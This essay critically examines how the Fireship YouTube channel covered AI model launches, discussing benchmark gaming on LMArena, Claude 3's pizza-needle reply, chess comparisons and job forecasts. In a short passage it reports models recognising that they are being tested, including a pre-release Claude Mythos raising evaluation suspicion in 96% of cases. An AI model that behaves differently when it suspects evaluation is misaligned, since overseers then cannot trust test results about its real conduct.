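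The joke is unfair about one of the main results. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning, xAI reported 15.9%, nearly double the 8.6% of the next best model, Claude Opus 4. Greg Kamradt, whose organisation runs the test, told Scientific American that his team had confirmed the result on questions xAI had no access to, and had approved the slide the company showed at the launch. This was the neutral check Delaney had asked for in 2023, and it was done before the episode came out.

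The evidence better supports his suspicion of the larger boast. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists results from Artificial Analysis in which Grok 4 came first on science questions, competition maths and one coding test, but second on another coding test and fourth on HumanEval. The test method again affected the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, xAI reported 25.4% for the model alone and 38.6% with tools, so viewers would have learned little from a single headline number without knowing whether the model had used tools. The independent results put Grok 4 among the best models of that summer, but they don't show that it was the best at everything.

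### Neutral judges and a handful of prompts

LMArena didn't make any of the models, and its voters didn't know whose answers they were reading, so it was about as close to a neutral third party as Delaney could have wanted. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

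This would inflate a rating even if all 27 versions were equally good. Each rating contains some random error, and the highest of 27 will on average be about two standard deviations too high, or about 20 points if the standard deviation is 10. Companies that got more of the voting data could also train their models for the kinds of questions visitors ask. By the study's estimate, even limited extra data could improve results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. These findings support Delaney's distrust of benchmarks but weaken his exception for neutral parties. Kamradt's puzzles were better protected because he kept the questions secret.

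*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that the votes measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions, and reveal little about long, consequential work. A programmer who spends an afternoon with a model, as Delaney did with Claude 3 in Next.js, learns things that a vote on a single answer cannot capture. The programmer also works with private code that no company has tuned its model for. Both are good reasons to try a model before paying for it.

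But "vibing" with a model has most of the weaknesses of an LMArena vote and fewer of the safeguards. Delaney is the only voter, and he knows which model he is using. Models also vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so a success "in a single shot" may be partly luck. Even Claude's perfect record on about ten Next.js prompts doesn't show that it rarely fails. A model that fails on a share p of such tasks has a (1 − p)^10 chance of completing ten without a failure, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. Delaney's result is therefore compatible with a model that fails on one task in four. The true uncertainty is greater, because all the prompts concerned the same app.

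Delaney's trials can reveal only large differences, such as the one between nearly perfect code and nonsense on his Svelte library. That difference may be what matters to a working programmer, but it doesn't justify calling a model the best coding AI available. A tester would need roughly 2,700 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.7-point gap between Gemini and GPT-4 on 5-shot MMLU at the usual 5% significance level. Svelte featured in at least three of Delaney's launch episodes between March 2024 and July 2025. If he had kept the prompts the same and published a count of the errors, he would have had a small benchmark that no AI company controlled.

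## The running joke that human-level AI has arrived

Delaney began the joke in March 2023, when he told viewers that GPT-4 had made him obsolete, and he worked it into most of that episode. In VoiceTube's transcript he says that the model's ability to read documentation is "going to make me homeless". He warns that GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, "may become the captain". He also adds "maybe" to his usual sign-off, "I will see you in the next one".

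A year later he was also joking about how often this happened. In The Code Report of 5 March 2024, on Claude 3, he says he is as sick of AI as his viewers are, then resets an imaginary counter to "zero days since a game-changing AI development", like a factory sign that counts the days since the last accident. He then denies, in the solemn tone of a celebrity facing a scandal, that he uses an AI voice in his videos, and finishes with "Okay, back to human mode".

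By 2025 the joke had appeared in video titles. In *Grok 4 pushes humanity closer to AGI… but there's a problem* (11 July 2025), Fireship makes a grand claim and then partly retracts it. The problem was probably Grok's behaviour. In the description, Fireship asks whether the model is still calling itself "MechaHitler", as it had in posts on X that week.

Delaney has no fixed catchphrase for the joke. The transcripts of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 episodes don't mention AGI at all, and neither "AGI is here" nor "AGI achieved" is among the three dozen Fireship titles in a July 2025 video listing or the longer collection on LunarCrush. He usually jokes about what human-level AI would do to people and leaves the term to the companies. Willison (2026) did quote an essay that opened with "AGI is here!" in January 2026, but its author meant it seriously, arguing that earlier systems such as AlphaGo each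 served one purpose, whereas language models had turned out to be general.

### Claude and the pizza toppings

The boldest version of the joke comes at the end of the Claude 3 episode, when Delaney describes a needle-in-a-haystack test. A tester hides one sentence in a very long text and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. Repeating the test with longer texts and different hiding places shows where the model's recall starts to fail. Delaney's example is a sentence from *Infinite Jest* hidden in *War and Peace*. The test mattered for Claude 3 because the model could take in 200,000 tokens at once and, he said, was capable of more than a million.

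Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that Claude 3 Opus found the needle more than 99% of the time and in some cases recognised that a person seemed to have inserted it. The same day, Alex Albert, who worked at Anthropic, posted on X an example of what he called "meta-awareness". The needle was a claim that figs, prosciutto and goat cheese make the most delicious pizza topping, and the haystack was a set of documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. Opus quoted the sentence and added that it was unrelated to the rest and might have been put there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

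Delaney reported the reply accurately and added that Claude had referred to itself in the first person. He then said, "In other words, it appears to have become self-aware".

Neither observation supports that conclusion. Claude uses the word "I" because Anthropic trained it to talk like an assistant, and other chatbots do the same. A text-predicting program should also find a sentence about pizza improbable in the middle of essays on startups. Anthropic had already seen the previous model, Claude 2.1, often decline to answer when the answer was in a single out-of-place sentence. Anthropic raised its score on one such test from 27% to 98% by starting the reply for it with a phrase about the most relevant sentence.

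Nvidia researcher Jim Fan offered an explanation on X at the time. People write and rate many of the answers that companies use to train chatbots, and they tend to favour answers that sound like an interesting AI. A model trained on those answers will sometimes sound self-aware.

By Bayes' rule, the reply is weak evidence that Claude is self-aware. It should multiply the odds of self-awareness by P(reply | self-aware) / P(reply | not self-aware). If ordinary training already makes such a reply fairly likely, and a self-aware model might just as well name the toppings and stop, this ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Albert also chose this reply because it was unusual.

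The reply does show that a model can recognise a test, which makes it harder to learn how the model behaves outside one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Delaney signals the joke in his next sentence. He says self-awareness "fits the narrative perfectly" because Claude is named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon once imagined a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to people, and added "I'm rooting for the machines". Shannon's remark is no evidence about the model, and Delaney's word "narrative" admits that he is putting together a story. He then thanks his viewers and signs off as usual.

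Most regular viewers would have understood this, but someone new to the subject could easily have believed Delaney. He never gives the ordinary explanation, and at the start of the video he uses Claude's "weird, self-aware remarks" as a reason to keep watching.

### Hype, fear and headlines

Much of the joking mocks what AI companies say about themselves. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as having PhD-level intelligence. Fireship (2025) responded in the description of *GPT-5 is here... Can it win back programmers?* that "the benchmarks aren't adding up", and asked whether the model was a major step towards AGI or "just another incremental upgrade". That October, after Alibaba announced a $52 billion plan to reach artificial superintelligence, he similarly asked whether the company's announcements could really help it get there.

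But Fireship doesn't always mock such claims. On 6 August 2025, two days before the GPT-5 episode, the channel covered Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds a user can move around in. According to the video's description, Genie 3 was "potentially laying the groundwork for AGI" and a huge leap forward in robotics. Google DeepMind had made almost the same claim in its announcement, calling such models a stepping stone to AGI. Fireship hedged with "potentially" but repeated the claim without irony.

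The jokes about work seem to come from a real worry, at least in the early episodes. In March 2023, Delaney singled out programming teachers, his own trade, as the people GPT-4 had made obsolete. In the same episode he says, "I keep telling myself I'm done making videos about AI", which sounds more tired than excited. He has also kept returning to the job market. His January 2025 video on technology trends links to a tracker of job openings, and he listed "Will GPT-5 replace developers?" among the topics of the GPT-5 episode.

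Many programmers shared the worry. In *The Post-Developer Era*, Comeau (2025) recalled that when GPT-4 appeared, people on Twitter generally expected it to make developers redundant within months. He argued at the time that the models would help developers, not replace them. He is also the course author who later reported a steep fall in sales, so Delaney's joke about teachers came uncomfortably close to describing his own situation, even though he had rejected the wider panic.

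Other programmers miss the work itself. In *85 posts tagged “careers”*, Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Scheff's "obituary for programming", which describes a job that paid people to solve logic puzzles and paid more for the trickier ones. Delaney's mock farewell in the GPT-4 episode has some of the same sadness, though it ends with a fake advertisement.

There is less evidence about Delaney's own feelings after 2023. He doesn't appear to have given an interview about AGI, and since 2024 a hired writer may have drafted some of the first-person lines.

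Some Fireship titles promise more than the video descriptions support, so a cynical viewer might think that the channel profits from the hype it mocks. *OpenAI just made your entire tech stack obsolete* (7 October 2025) is about features that, according to its description, "could change the way developers build AI-powered applications". But this habit is older than the AI boom. Fireship called a new project "The Web3 Killer" in June 2022, and has since called other projects killers of the app framework React Native and the code editor Cursor.

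LunarCrush's engagement counts only weakly support the idea that mentioning AGI draws an audience. The Grok 4 episode had 1.5 million engagements and the "obsolete" episode had 1.1 million, compared with 531,000 for *Alibaba is going all in on Qwen*. But two episodes about Google's command-line tool and a new version of Cursor also reached 1.1 million, with much calmer titles. An episode on Claude 3.7, described only as a model that "goes hard for programmers", reached 2 million, although it had been online for longer. Programmers seem to care at least as much about whether a video covers a tool they might use as about whether it mentions AGI.

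### The chess comparison

In the GPT-4 episode, Delaney also said, more seriously, that GPT-4's programming ability was "basically where chess engines were at in the early nineties". Good players could still beat the engines then, but "10 years later, they didn't have a chance".

This overrated GPT-4. The best chess computers were already beating almost everyone by 1990. Deep Thought had defeated the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, although it lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov the following year. GPT-4, by contrast, failed about two-thirds of the LeetCode problems in OpenAI's technical report. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was 392, which put it below the 5th percentile of participants.

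Delaney was right about the direction but much too cautious about the speed. METR, which tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. AI programming had gone from GPT-4's contest failures to this level in three years and eight months. Chess programs took longer even though they started from a stronger position, and the world champion Vladimir Kramnik could still draw a match against the program Deep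 Fritz in 2002.

The comparison works less well for programming as a job. A chess game has fixed rules and a clear winner, while programmers often have to find out what a customer wants and decide whether the software is good enough. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures.

Delaney was more sceptical about AI by January 2026. In a Fireship video on technology trends published on the 14th, he said that AI coding tools were "still nowhere close to replacing human engineers", according to WordSpike's *The unhinged world of tech in 2026* (2026), a machine-made summary that quotes a few of his lines. He expected work for "code janitors", who would clean up the mess AI tools made, and cited a US government forecast of 15% growth in software development jobs through 2034. According to both WordSpike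 and a second automatic summary, Summify's *The unhinged world of tech in 2026*, he also thought that language models had plateaued after GPT-5. He still called the technology "legit amazing".

The plateau claim was wrong. That same month, Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like "an inflection point". METR later estimated that its time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown roughly sevenfold in the 10.2 months between Delaney's video and METR's November report.

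His claim about jobs has held up better than the plateau claim, and better than a prominent opposing prediction. In February, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code said that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year (Munis, 2026, *It’s going to be painful for a lot of people*). In early December, companies still employed people with that title. But "nowhere close" is hard to defend when models match skilled programmers on many of METR's tasks, even if companies still need engineers to choose the work and check the results.

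Delaney was sceptical again in April, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. According to *Claude Mythos is too dangerous for public consumption*, BibiGPT's automatic summary of the episode, he suggested that the warning might be marketing. He accepted that Mythos was better than earlier models and had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But he attributed much of its success to expensive runs of thousands of copies in parallel, and objected that Anthropic had switched off some of Firefox's defences before testing the model on it. The Firefox objection is fair, since a real attacker would have to get past those defences too. His objection about expense is weaker, because an attacker with enough money could pay for the same search and the bug would be just as dangerous.
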